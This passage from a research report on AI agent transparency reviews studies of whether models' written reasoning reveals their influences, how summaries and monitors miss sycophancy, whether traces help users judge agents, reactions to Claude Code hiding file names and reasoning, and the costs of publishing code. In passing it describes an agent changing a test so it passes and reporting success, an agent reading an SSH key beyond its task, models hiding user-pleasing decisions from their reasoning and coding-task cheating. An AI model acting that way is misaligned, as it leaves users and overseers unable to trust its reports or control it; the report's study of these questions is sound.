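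The researchers counted how often an answer followed the user's views and how often the reasoning recorded a decision to do so. Suppose 50 of 100 answers follow the user's views, and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those 50. The share of all answers that follow the user's views without a record is then:

0.50 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.20, or 20%

For every model, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came through a tool. It was usually also higher when the model had to infer the user's views from raw material. A second judging model gave different rates but reproduced the main findings.

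The true differences may be somewhat smaller, because each question had only two sides and some answers would have matched the user's views by chance, with no decision to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the evidence. They inserted the tool calls themselves, so the experiment doesn't cover what agents choose to look up.

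Telling models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed the difference in record quality between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In some cases, the difference narrowed because the records for user messages got worse. Reasoning can also change when a model expects someone to monitor it.

### How much an incomplete account is worth

Reasoning that omits a hint can still be true in what it does say. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, though they don't claim that all reasoning is faithful. Some incompleteness is unavoidable because no short text could describe everything that happens inside a model. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that hint tests labeled unfaithful was faithful by other tests. When models had more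 room to reason, they mentioned the hint far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the text never mentions it.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR suggests treating written reasoning as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, rather than as a full account of its thinking. If models use it this way, the reasoning should be most informative about actions that take several steps to plan.

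The evidence on monitoring mostly fits this view. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in which a model tried to detect behavior such as cheating on a coding task. In almost every setting, it did much better with the reasoning than with only the actions and final outputs. One exception was a test of whether the model was trying to please the user, where the reasoning revealed very little. Gema and colleagues studied a similar tendency and also found little benefit. Their monitor tried to score answers that followed the user's views above other answers, and it ranked them correctly 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the reasoning had added only one or two points when the user's views were in the message, and no detectable amount when they came from a tool. Published reasoning will therefore probably help auditors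 more in finding planned shortcuts than in finding subtle bias.

Even when the reasoning mentions the right influence, a reader may not be able to tell how much it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by stopping a model before and after it and letting the model finish the problem 50 times from each point. The step's importance is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer:

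importance of a step = success rate after the step − success rate before it

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and this changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the rate rose from about 52% to 94%, giving that step an importance of 0.42. The two sentences look equally important on the page. Language models that read the text picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best achievable score. Du and colleagues used small models on mathematics problems, so agents may behave differently. Researchers can repeat the measurement on any model whose weights are public, but for a closed model they would need the provider to let them restart its reasoning partway through.

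### What a summary loses

Outsiders often get only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI's API returned summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens. What Anthropic showed varied by model, and some of its newest models omitted the reasoning by default.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares summaries from Claude models with the reasoning they summarize, which was about five times as long. In nine of 18 traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it, so an auditor who reads the derivation may be reading a justification rather than how the model found the answer. One summary left out all the mathematics and covered only the end of the reasoning, which was about how to format the answer.

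A separate, usually weaker model writes these summaries, so they can contain mistakes as well as omissions. An auditor who finds no mention of a shortcut in a summary can't tell whether the original model never considered it or the summariser left it out. OpenAI's monitors had the full reasoning, so outsiders who get only summaries will probably detect less.

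## Do users who see a trace judge the agent better?

The people who looked for planted errors in research papers had an hour each, and some had an AI assistant. Most users get only an answer or a changed file, perhaps with a trace, and soon have to decide whether to use it. A trace improves their judgement only if it widens the gap between how often they accept correct work and how often they accept faulty work.

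The most direct measurements come from experiments in which people judged a model's answers to questions and the trace was the model's written reasoning. Studies of people working with agents are closer to everyday use but measure judgement less well.

### Exam problems that users could not solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested users who had little to go on except what the model showed them. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates recruited online, who knew enough to follow a solution but usually not enough to work one out themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

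The researchers assigned 25 participants to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, another model's summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
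|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The paper also gives a second set of accuracy figures that differ slightly, apparently because they leave out a few responses. Half of the answers were wrong, so anyone can work out the acceptance of wrong answers from accuracy and recall, the share of right answers that participants accepted:

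acceptance of wrong answers = 100% − (2 × accuracy − recall)

This gives 100 − (2 × 60.4 − 76.0), or about 55%, for the trace. The same formula gives 53% for the answer alone and 47% for the arguments on both sides. The small differences from the table don't change the overall result.

### Persuasion or information?

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 6 points with the answer alone and 21 points with the trace, as large as with the arguments for and against. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct.

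The conclusion fits the one-sided argument a little better. That argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, though it raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

The paper also states that traces significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. In its results, false trust was lower with the trace, and no significance test compares these two groups, because every test compares a group with the one that saw arguments on both sides. Compared with that group, people who saw only the answer made significantly fewer correct judgements, and people who saw the one-sided argument accepted significantly more wrong answers. But for both differences, simpler comparisons in the same paper give intervals that include no difference. Acceptance of wrong answers did not differ significantly between people who saw the trace and people who saw arguments on both sides (p = 0.14).

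A rough calculation supplies the missing comparison between the trace and the answer alone. If every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for the trace's effect would run from about 2 to 28 points for right answers, and from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise for wrong ones. The true intervals are probably wider because each participant made several judgements. The experiment therefore neither demonstrates nor rules out the overtrust that Palod and colleagues warn about.

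Even on the more favourable reading, the trace did not help people reject wrong answers, and they still accepted more than half of them. How much this matters depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers and 90 are right. At the rates in this experiment, someone who reads the traces would accept about 68 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so false trust would be about 7%. Someone who accepts everything would have false trust of 10%, but would also have the other 22 right answers. People would probably accept more from an agent they knew to be reliable, so these rates would not carry over exactly.

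The trace helped on problems that participants did not already know how to solve. When they said they could not solve a problem, they judged 47% of the answers correctly with the answer alone and 59% with the trace. When they thought they might solve it given time, the figures were 47% and 62%. When they said they knew the solution immediately, they did worse with the trace, judging 64% correctly compared with 80% with the answer alone. This comparison seems to involve few judgements, so it is weak evidence that a trace harms the judgement of people who already know the solution.

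Participants' opinions of the traces were a poor guide to whether the traces improved their judgement, so developers will learn little about this by asking users whether they like them. In 57% of cases, participants said that the trace helped them understand how the model reached its answer. This was the lowest figure for any explanation. The one-sided argument scored 83%, although the model that wrote it had played no part in producing the answer. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

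Users accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the answer, 7 points less than when they saw the answer alone, though this difference was not significant. It is not clear why these arguments would help. In the paper's example, the answer is correct, and the arguments against it list mistakes that someone might make on this kind of problem without identifying one in the solution. General doubts like these may prompt users to look again, but users may also find them easier to dismiss after seeing them attached to dozens of correct answers. An experiment with eight problems would not reveal this.

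### Flaws in the reasoning

A user who reads a trace may also want to know whether the reasoning is sound, not only whether the answer is right. Whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer is a separate question. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people notice flaws in a model's reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw one case: a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

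The researchers checked the reasoning for errors, then planted one flaw in most cases by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

Participants reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in about 16% of the cases with no flaw. An omission is hard to notice because the reader has to realise that something should be there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state, so participants may not have been careless every time they missed one. Omissions were also the most common flaw the researchers found in the ordinary reasoning of six models.

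This is another reason to prefer full traces to summaries, since readers are unlikely to notice that a summary has left out a step.

Models that checked the reasoning had similar trouble with omissions. They caught 31% of them when asked a general question about errors, but 79% when the prompt described the possible types of error. They raised false alarms on 20% of sound cases with either prompt. A short checklist beside a trace might help people in the same way, though Park and colleagues did not test one.

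The researchers tested tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps" to the reasoning. Participants reported errors in 50% of cases when the reasoning sounded hesitant, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it sounded confident. Their trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include cases without flaws, since all three are below the 58% average for flawed cases. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, although the researchers report that the effect was strongest for omissions.

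### Why trust followed the verdict

Park and colleagues also varied whether the model's verdict matched the label in the benchmark that supplied the cases. For each situation, some participants saw the matching verdict and others saw the opposite one. In the table, "right" means the verdict matched the label, which reflects a consensus among annotators.

| Reasoning | Error reported, right verdict | Error reported, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
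|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Users trusted the system more when it reached the right verdict through self-contradictory reasoning than when it reached the wrong verdict through sound reasoning. Across all cases, agreement with the verdict and trust in the system had a correlation of 0.82.

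This is partly because people already have opinions about moral questions. They can compare the verdict with their own view before reading the reasoning, and there is no agreed answer to show them they are wrong. The trust question was also about whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements, and a verdict that seems plainly wrong is a fair reason to say no, however tidy the argument for it.

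Disagreement also made people readier to report errors, but no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Participants who saw the wrong verdict reported every kind of error more often, by 17 to 27 points, but they also reported errors in sound reasoning 23 points more often.

Participants trusted the system less when they noticed a flaw in its reasoning. Those who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed the flaw gave it 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Among people shown an omission, 27.5% missed it and also strongly agreed with the verdict or trusted the system, roughly twice the share for the other flaws. Participants seem to have misjudged the system mainly because they missed flaws in its reasoning.

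A result that looks right can mislead an agent's users. The owner of the invoicing program hoped to hear "The test now passes", so once the agent reports this, the owner has little reason to open the trace and find the step where the agent changed the test.

### When the task is too easy

Other experiments can miss an effect because the participants hardly need the trace. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) built two interactive displays of DeepSeek R1's reasoning, one as nested blocks and the other as a timeline. Eighteen people used both displays and the raw text, with a different problem for each format, and judged whether the model's final answer was correct.

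Seventeen of the 18 participants judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. Even a perfect display could have corrected only one of the raw-text judgements. Felder and colleagues attribute the high scores to easy questions. One question asked how many clips a girl had sold in two months if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. A participant could work that out faster than they could read the model's reasoning.

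The displays did help in other ways. Participants wrote better summaries of the model's strategy and found the work easier. They also estimated much more accurately how much of the model's reasoning was spent on checking, but the displays showed that figure directly. These results do not show that a clearer trace would lead to better decisions about harder answers. The study also could not measure the effect of having a trace, because all three conditions included one.

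Palod and colleagues, by contrast, used exam questions so hard that people who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Most work with agents falls between these extremes. The owner of the invoicing program, for example, could open the changed file and check the repair, but might not bother if it took ten minutes.

Earlier research on AI explanations suggests that the effort of checking them matters a lot. Palod and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether it was right or wrong. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found the same pattern with language models, although sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to verify. On this evidence,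 a trace is more likely to help if it includes something a user can check quickly, such as a link to a source or the exact line that the agent changed, than if it only offers a page of fluent reasoning.

### People working with agents

Spreadsheets are a good place to test this because an agent's formulas can be wrong and still produce plausible numbers. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that works in steps. It pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user can read an explanation, see the formula and the cells it uses, ask a question or request a change. If the change affects later steps, Pista redoes them on a separate branch and keeps the original version.

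Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one financial task with Pista and another with a stripped-down version that made all the changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five requirements.

| | Pista | Stripped-down version |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
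| Average length of a prompt | 13 words | 28 words |

Participants understood the agent's work better with Pista. The last two differences in the table were statistically significant, but Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the first two. The gain in requirements met was about one for every seven sessions, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 16 people. The count of problems includes some that Pista itself flagged.

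Participants also said they trusted Pista more. One added that this trust made thorough checking seem less necessary. Sabouri and colleagues consider the extra trust well founded because users had seen the work develop. But the finished spreadsheets met only about half the requirements with either version, so higher trust was not clearly an improvement. To find out whether it was, the researchers would have needed to record which results each participant accepted and whether those results were correct.

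Only six of the 16 participants used the display of formulas and cell ranges, even though it was a click away and is the most direct evidence of whether a step is right. Fifteen used the branches and ten used the explanations.

Web agents often leave a different kind of record, a video of the screen. In *ReUseIt* (2026), Liu, Sra and colleagues gave six employees of a large company recordings of failed runs and the plan the agent had followed. Each person reviewed three runs, taking about 15 minutes in total to find the faults and another 15 or so to write better instructions. The participants already knew the runs had failed, so they only had to work out where.

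The mistakes were often small. On a travel site, for example, an agent trying to add adults clicked the plus sign next to "children". Participants found some faults easily, but they often could not tell why the agent had done something or whether the website had malfunctioned. One participant could not find the article the agent had selected anywhere on the page.

Liu and colleagues then built ReUseIt, a system that gives both the agent and the user something definite to check. It runs a task several times and turns past failures into conditions the agent must check. For example, after typing a departure city, the agent has to confirm that the box contains that city. If the check fails and the agent can't recover, the user gets a message explaining where the run went wrong and why.

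Nine people, four of them from the earlier group, reviewed recordings with these messages. Seven found the messages helpful for understanding the agent's problems, compared with five when the agent had followed an ordinary plan. One participant said the conditions showed where to look, so there was no need to watch everything closely. The study collected these opinions but did not measure how well people distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

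The checks helped the agent more than they helped the people supervising it. On a separate set of fifteen tasks, the agent succeeded 49% of the time with an ordinary plan and 70% of the time with a plan that also included checks and instructions for recovering from failures. In the user study, people's corrections raised its success rate only from 86.5% to 87.0%.

The closest test of how well users judge an agent's work is still the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers (46%) from a web agent with either of two trace displays, which is not far below the 54% for exam answers with a trace. The people, tasks and tools were all different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it is some reason to doubt that records of actions protect users much better than written reasoning does.

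### During the run or afterwards?

Sabouri and colleagues argue that people oversee an agent better by taking part in its work than by reviewing the work at the end. There are good reasons to expect this. In a ten-step task, a user who corrects a wrong assumption at the second step keeps the next eight from being built on it. The correction can also be short, because the user doesn't have to explain which step it concerns. And a user who has just predicted what the agent will do next may notice an unexpected action that would look ordinary in a finished record.

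The Pista experiment can't show whether seeing a trace helps users judge the agent, however, because it compared Pista's pauses with a stripped-down version that gave participants a summary instead of a full record. Pista also added explanations, formulas, suggested questions and branches, and any of these could have produced the better understanding. The reviewers in the ReUseIt studies, by contrast, saw recordings but could not step in during the run.

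A better test would give three groups the same agent with the same planted faults. The first group would approve or change each step as it happened. The second would see the same steps and explanations after the run, with the same chance to make corrections. The third would see only a summary. The researchers would count how many faulty and sound results each group accepted and measure how long the work took.

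Pausing for approval is reasonable in a 15-minute spreadsheet task, but if an agent takes thousands of steps, approving every one would wear users out. People may also approve steps out of habit. Sabouri and colleagues cite a study by Gaole He and colleagues in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled users, so giving people a chance to step in does not guarantee that they will use it well. Pausing only at steps that are risky or hard to undo would take less of the user's time, if the agent code could identify those steps reliably.

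Publishing a trace does not give anyone this kind of control, since outsiders can only read it after the run. Publishing agent code can help indirectly, because other researchers can add pauses, checks or opposing arguments to an agent and measure whether users make better decisions. Liu and colleagues built ReUseIt on Magentic-UI, Microsoft's open-source web agent, and Sabouri and colleagues have put Pista's code online.

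## Does openness lead more people to adopt an agent?

Openness could increase an agent's use by attracting new users, giving existing users a reason to stay, or satisfying organisations that won't buy an agent without it. No study seems to have isolated any of these effects for agents, so the evidence has to come from usage figures, complaints and research on AI in general.

### Popular agents, open and closed

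Both open and closed agents have attracted a lot of users. On 2 February 2026, OpenAI announced that more than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month. Ten days later, Anthropic said Claude Code's annualised revenue was above $2.5 billion. These figures measure different things, so they don't show which agent had more users.

Figures for community projects are even harder to interpret. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub by the end of January 2026, but starring a project only bookmarks it, and people often star software they never run. Stars and downloads are also the usual public measures for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, because people can run it on their own machines.

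Even comparable counts would not show how much openness contributed to adoption. OpenAI said use of Codex had doubled since mid-December, when it released a new model for the agent. Codex's code had been public since April 2025, so the new model is a likelier reason for the increase. Many people also got Codex as part of a ChatGPT subscription. Google launched Gemini CLI in June 2025 with open code and 1,000 free model requests a day, and reported a million developers by October. Many of them might have come for the free requests even if the code had been closed. In 2026, Google moved its consumers to a closed successor, so it evidently did not consider open code essential to keeping them.

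Adjusting for price would not fully solve the problem, because openness can affect price. OpenHands lets users choose the model, so they can pick a cheap one or run one on their own computer. A comparison that held price constant would leave out this benefit of openness.

Individual users give mixed reasons too. In February, SOLAR_FIELDS (2026), a heavy Claude Code user, wrote on Hacker News that they were spending much more time with Codex. They mentioned Codex's open-source tools, but also improvements in its latest version and Claude Code updates that kept breaking things.

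### "Read 3 files"

In late January 2026, Anthropic removed some information from Claude Code's default display. The reaction is the best evidence on whether visibility helps an agent keep its users. The dispute was about what users could see of their own runs, and Claude Code's source was closed both before and after the change.

According to Tessl, which makes software for coding agents, earlier versions of Claude Code listed each file the agent read, such as package.json or README.md, with the number of lines. Version 2.1.20 replaced the list with a summary line such as "Read 3 files", and users had to press a keyboard shortcut to see the details. A developer called Yoshi objected in a blog post titled *Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down*, which led to a Hacker News discussion of nearly 400 comments. Cherny, the Claude Code engineer, took part as bcherny.

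Several people in the discussion had used the file names to catch mistakes early. One user, steinnes, would interrupt the agent and give it more context, which saved thousands of tokens. The company where another user, btown, was chief technology officer had files containing the word "payment" in unrelated parts of its code, so btown wanted to see the names for the first three seconds, check that Claude was looking in the right place, and then turn to another task.

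Users also debated whether showing file names helps security. The user espeed had seen Claude Code read an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and reported it to Anthropic in January. Espeed would not have known the extent of the problem without seeing the file name. Another user, dns_snek, replied that nobody's security should depend on spotting one message among so much output, especially as an agent could read the key inside a script that it called a test. Wowfunhappy agreed that users would miss things, but pointed out that hiding the names guaranteed they would never notice. The names are therefore weak protection against a malicious agent, but they can still alert a user when an agent oversteps its task without malicious intent.

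The change was most serious for ctoth, a screen-reader user and chief technology officer of an accessibility company, who wrote: "Sighted users lost convenience. I lost the ability to trust the tool." A sighted person can skip a long display, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. The summary line gave ctoth too little information, and the detailed view added reasoning, file contents and the records of other agents. The old list of names had been usable, with a level of detail between the two.

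When someone suggested that ctoth switch to Codex, ctoth replied that it was slightly worse with a screen reader, which repeated text and read out stray symbols. Codex's code was public, so a programmer could try to fix this, but publishing it had not made the output accessible.

### Anthropic's defence and partial reversal

Cherny argued that the old display no longer suited the way people used the agent. He said early versions could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, whereas the latest model often ran for minutes, hours or days. He added that the output could overwhelm users and that some terminals were slow to draw it. Anthropic had tested the new display internally for more than a month, and he said the result was "an experience that most users preferred", though he gave no figures. He accepted that it had failed some users.

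His remedy was to change the existing verbose mode, an optional setting for more detailed output, so that it showed file names and search patterns without the reasoning. This let users see the names again, but some did not realise that the mode had changed, and others had relied on the detail it used to show. One user had scripts that depended on the old output. Cherny conceded that Anthropic should probably have renamed the setting.

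Anthropic restored a little more in the default display on 17 February. Its list of changes shows what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the default display | How to see more |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | A count replaces the names of files the agent has read | Keyboard shortcut, and later verbose mode |
| 17 February | The current file or search pattern appears under the count while the agent is working | Same |
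| 20 March | Several look-ups in an outside service shrink to one line naming the service | Keyboard shortcut |
| 30 March to 3 April | Summaries of the model's reasoning are off | A line in the settings file |

The February fix helps someone who is watching the agent, but not someone who comes back ten minutes later. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, a page describing an unofficial patch, explains that the program already had the file names but stopped displaying them when the line collapsed, and the patch restores them. Users of an open agent can make this kind of change in the published source and offer it to the developers, while users of a closed one have to modify a finished program and may have to do it again after an update.

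### Turning off the reasoning summaries

The last change in the table removed information that many users had valued for other reasons. Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026) lists it among minor improvements under "Other wins" and gives the setting that restores the summaries. Some people probably saw the change earlier, because the reasoning text had disappeared from benvanik's session logs by 12 March.

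Besides claiming that most people did not read the reasoning, bcherny said that Claude Code responds faster without the summaries because they take time to produce. Anthropic had shown users a dialog when it lowered the default reasoning effort, but he did not mention one for this change.

Some users had built their own tools to supervise agents through their reasoning. One user, gck1, ran agents unattended alongside a program that searched their reasoning for warning signs. If the model called a fix "pragmatic", the program stopped it and told it to make the correct fix instead. Another user, andersa, had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing, so a rule like this would also interrupt some good work. But with the default settings, gck1 could no longer choose to accept those interruptions in order to catch bad fixes.

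The unease continued into May. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report from workshops in London. Some developers there felt that the agent was pushing them out of programming, and noted that it no longer showed its reasoning. *Always Show Thinking*, the page for another unofficial patch, links to a GitHub request to make the reasoning visible. The request had 195 reactions.

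### What complaints can and cannot show

The complaints are good evidence that the file names were useful. Steinnes and btown explained how they used the names, which Anthropic could not have learned by counting how many people opened the detailed view. One credible account is also enough to show that the change created an accessibility problem.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how many users wanted the names. If an agent has a million users and 200 complain, it could be that 5% of users want the names and one in 250 of those writes a comment, or that half want them and one in 2,500 writes. Some users will have stopped using the agent without complaining, while others never looked at the names or preferred the shorter display. One participant in the thread wanted Claude to hide all the code and show only summaries, plans, decisions and questions. Another, dinp, had missed the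 names but assumed that nobody else did.

Cherny's claim about "most users" has a similar weakness, because the only testing he described was the trial inside Anthropic. Staff who build or know the product may need fewer clues about what it is doing than customers do. Even if most customers did prefer the short display, a minority could lose much more from the change than the majority gained, which is a reason to offer a setting, as many commenters asked.

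Votes on GitHub give a rough idea of what active users wanted most. A participant called deaux pointed out that the top request for Claude Code had 2,550 votes and the next had 563. The top request was for Claude Code to read AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that many other coding agents accept. Any request for file names or visible reasoning therefore had at most 563 votes at the time. People who vote on GitHub are hardly typical users, but they seem to have cared more about using the same instructions with different agents than about seeing what one agent was doing.

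Few of the complaints show that anyone left. A user called sdoering had been about to move to a more expensive Claude plan but decided against it and planned to evaluate competitors. In another reply to Boris Cherny, a participant argued that developers could switch freely, by connecting Claude Code to another company's model or by using an open-source agent. If that is right, a small loss of trust could drive people away. But the comments record what people intended to do during an argument, and some of those people will have stayed.

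Fortune (2026) argued in April that accusations of poor candour were especially dangerous for Anthropic because the company had tried to build a reputation for transparency. This is plausible, but it would be hard to test with that spring's cancellations, because the quality of Claude Code's work was declining in the same weeks and that alone gave paying customers good reason to leave.

### Surveys and experiments

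The broadest figures on the use of open AI come from organisations with a stake in the results. *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, a 2025 report by the Linux Foundation, found that 89% of organisations using AI had some open-source AI in their systems. The foundation hosts open-source projects, and Meta, which was promoting its own open-weight models, commissioned the report. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated the same year that open models handled only 13% of companies' AI workloads, down from 19% six months earlier.

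Both figures could be right, because a company that uses one open-source library and sends all its work to a closed model would count towards the 89% while adding nothing to the 13%. Neither figure measures the use of agents. The foundation's report also found that many organisations chose open-source AI to save money, and those organisations may have no interest in inspecting it.

In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022), König, Wurster and Siewert asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between imaginary AI assistants with different features and prices. Because features and prices varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each affected people's choices. Participants preferred assistants that could explain themselves, but a small increase in price cancelled that preference.

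This suggests that consumers will pay something for transparency, though not much. However, the assistants were hypothetical, and a built-in explanation differs from published code or a full trace. Someone who has just watched an agent change the wrong file may value transparency more than someone filling in a questionnaire.

### What organisations require

Organisations that buy an agent may need records for their own security staff, which is a much narrower demand than asking for publication. Anthropic has added features for these customers while keeping Claude Code closed. Its changelog lists support for OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending software records to a monitoring system. Since March 2026, those records have left out the details of each tool call unless the customer turns them on. In February, Anthropic added an event that fires when someone changes a configuration file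 during a session, and said the event would help companies with security auditing.

A bank that requires detailed logs could therefore still buy a closed agent, and it might reject an open-source agent whose logs are hard to export.

Governments can also use purchasing rules to seek transparency from vendors without requiring publication. A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. It allowed vendors to show they met one of the conditions by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or other documents. It also directed officials to avoid requiring model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. A rule like this gives vendors a reason to disclose information to the buyer, but little reason to publish agent code.

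These examples show what a buyer can ask for, but not how often openness decides a purchase. Better evidence would come from tenders that score bidders on source access or logs, because the scores and results together would show whether an open agent won because of those points.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The developer of an agent whose code is already public could test whether openness attracts users. Half the visitors to its website, chosen at random, would see a prominent statement that the code is open, with a link. The other half would see the same page without it. The agent, model and price would be identical, so any difference in sign-ups would come from the statement. The test would measure whether telling visitors about openness leads more of them to sign up, but would miss users who arrive because another programmer read the code and recommended the agent.

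It would need a lot of visitors. Suppose 10% normally sign up and the developer wants to detect a rise to 11%. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of visitors in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 14,700

A second experiment could test retention by showing some new users a full list of the agent's actions and others a summary line, while letting both groups change the display in the same setting. After three months, the developer would compare how many people in each group still used the agent and how many had changed the setting. Anthropic could have run this test with file names before changing the default for everyone. The developer should also plant some faulty results and record how often each group accepts them, because a display could keep more users by making them trust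 bad work.

To study organisations, researchers could adapt the German study by showing purchasing managers pairs of agents that differ in price, accuracy, source access and log export, and asking which they would buy. Varying source access and log export separately would show whether managers want to read the code or only to keep a record of what the agent did.

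## What does publishing cost?

In 2026, some organisations that had published their code for years began to withdraw it because they feared that AI had made security flaws in public code much easier to find. Developers who publish agent traces also risk exposing customers' data, helping competitors and spoiling benchmarks. Somebody also has to maintain whatever they release.

### Cal.com closes its source

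Cal.com, a scheduling company, announced on 14 April 2026 that it was closing its source code after five years of open development. Pumfleet argues in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that finding flaws used to take an expert a lot of time, while AI can now search a whole public codebase systematically. He adds that each AI scanner the company looked at reported different flaws, so there was no reliable list of what to fix.

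The announcement mentions no attack on Cal.com and does not estimate how much safer closed code would be. Its main example is a 27-year-old flaw that AI found in an open-source operating system. It's FOSS identifies the system as OpenBSD and notes that its developers have since fixed the flaw, so the example also shows AI helping defenders. Cal.com's production code already differed from the public version, with major rewrites of authentication and data handling, so attackers could not rely on the public code to understand the most sensitive parts of the service. The company still offers a reduced open version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists.

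Discourse (2026), which had developed its forum software in public for 13 years, replied that it would stay open source. It agreed that open-source companies had to adapt to AI but disagreed that closing the source was the solution, even for companies that run their software as an online service.

### The UK government's guidance

NHS England reached the same conclusion as Cal.com a few weeks later. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) reports that NHS England ordered staff in early May to remove public access to several hundred code repositories. It had received reports of vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful Anthropic model for defensive security work. Independent researchers had already saved copies of the code.

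On 14 May, the Government Digital Service and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which tells public bodies to keep code open by default. It says that source code can help attackers work faster and that AI may increase this advantage, but that the advantage is modest compared with the flaws themselves and the time teams take to fix them. Under the guidance, a team that wants to close its code should write a short threat model that identifies the attacker and explains what publication adds and how harm could realistically follow. Any exception should be narrow and have an end date.

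The guidance also sets a minimum standard for open code. Each repository needs a named owner, a monitored address for security reports, automated checks and agreed deadlines for fixes, and it must contain no passwords. The guidance advises a team that can't meet this standard to find the staff to do so or retire the service, because closing the code would leave the flaws in place. The advice is sensible, but the guidance bases its judgement of the risk on "user research" and gives no measurement of how much source code helps an attacker.

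NHS England continued anyway. Näder (2026) reports in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that about a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organisations disappeared from public view between May and late November. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public code.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the count for May.

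| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
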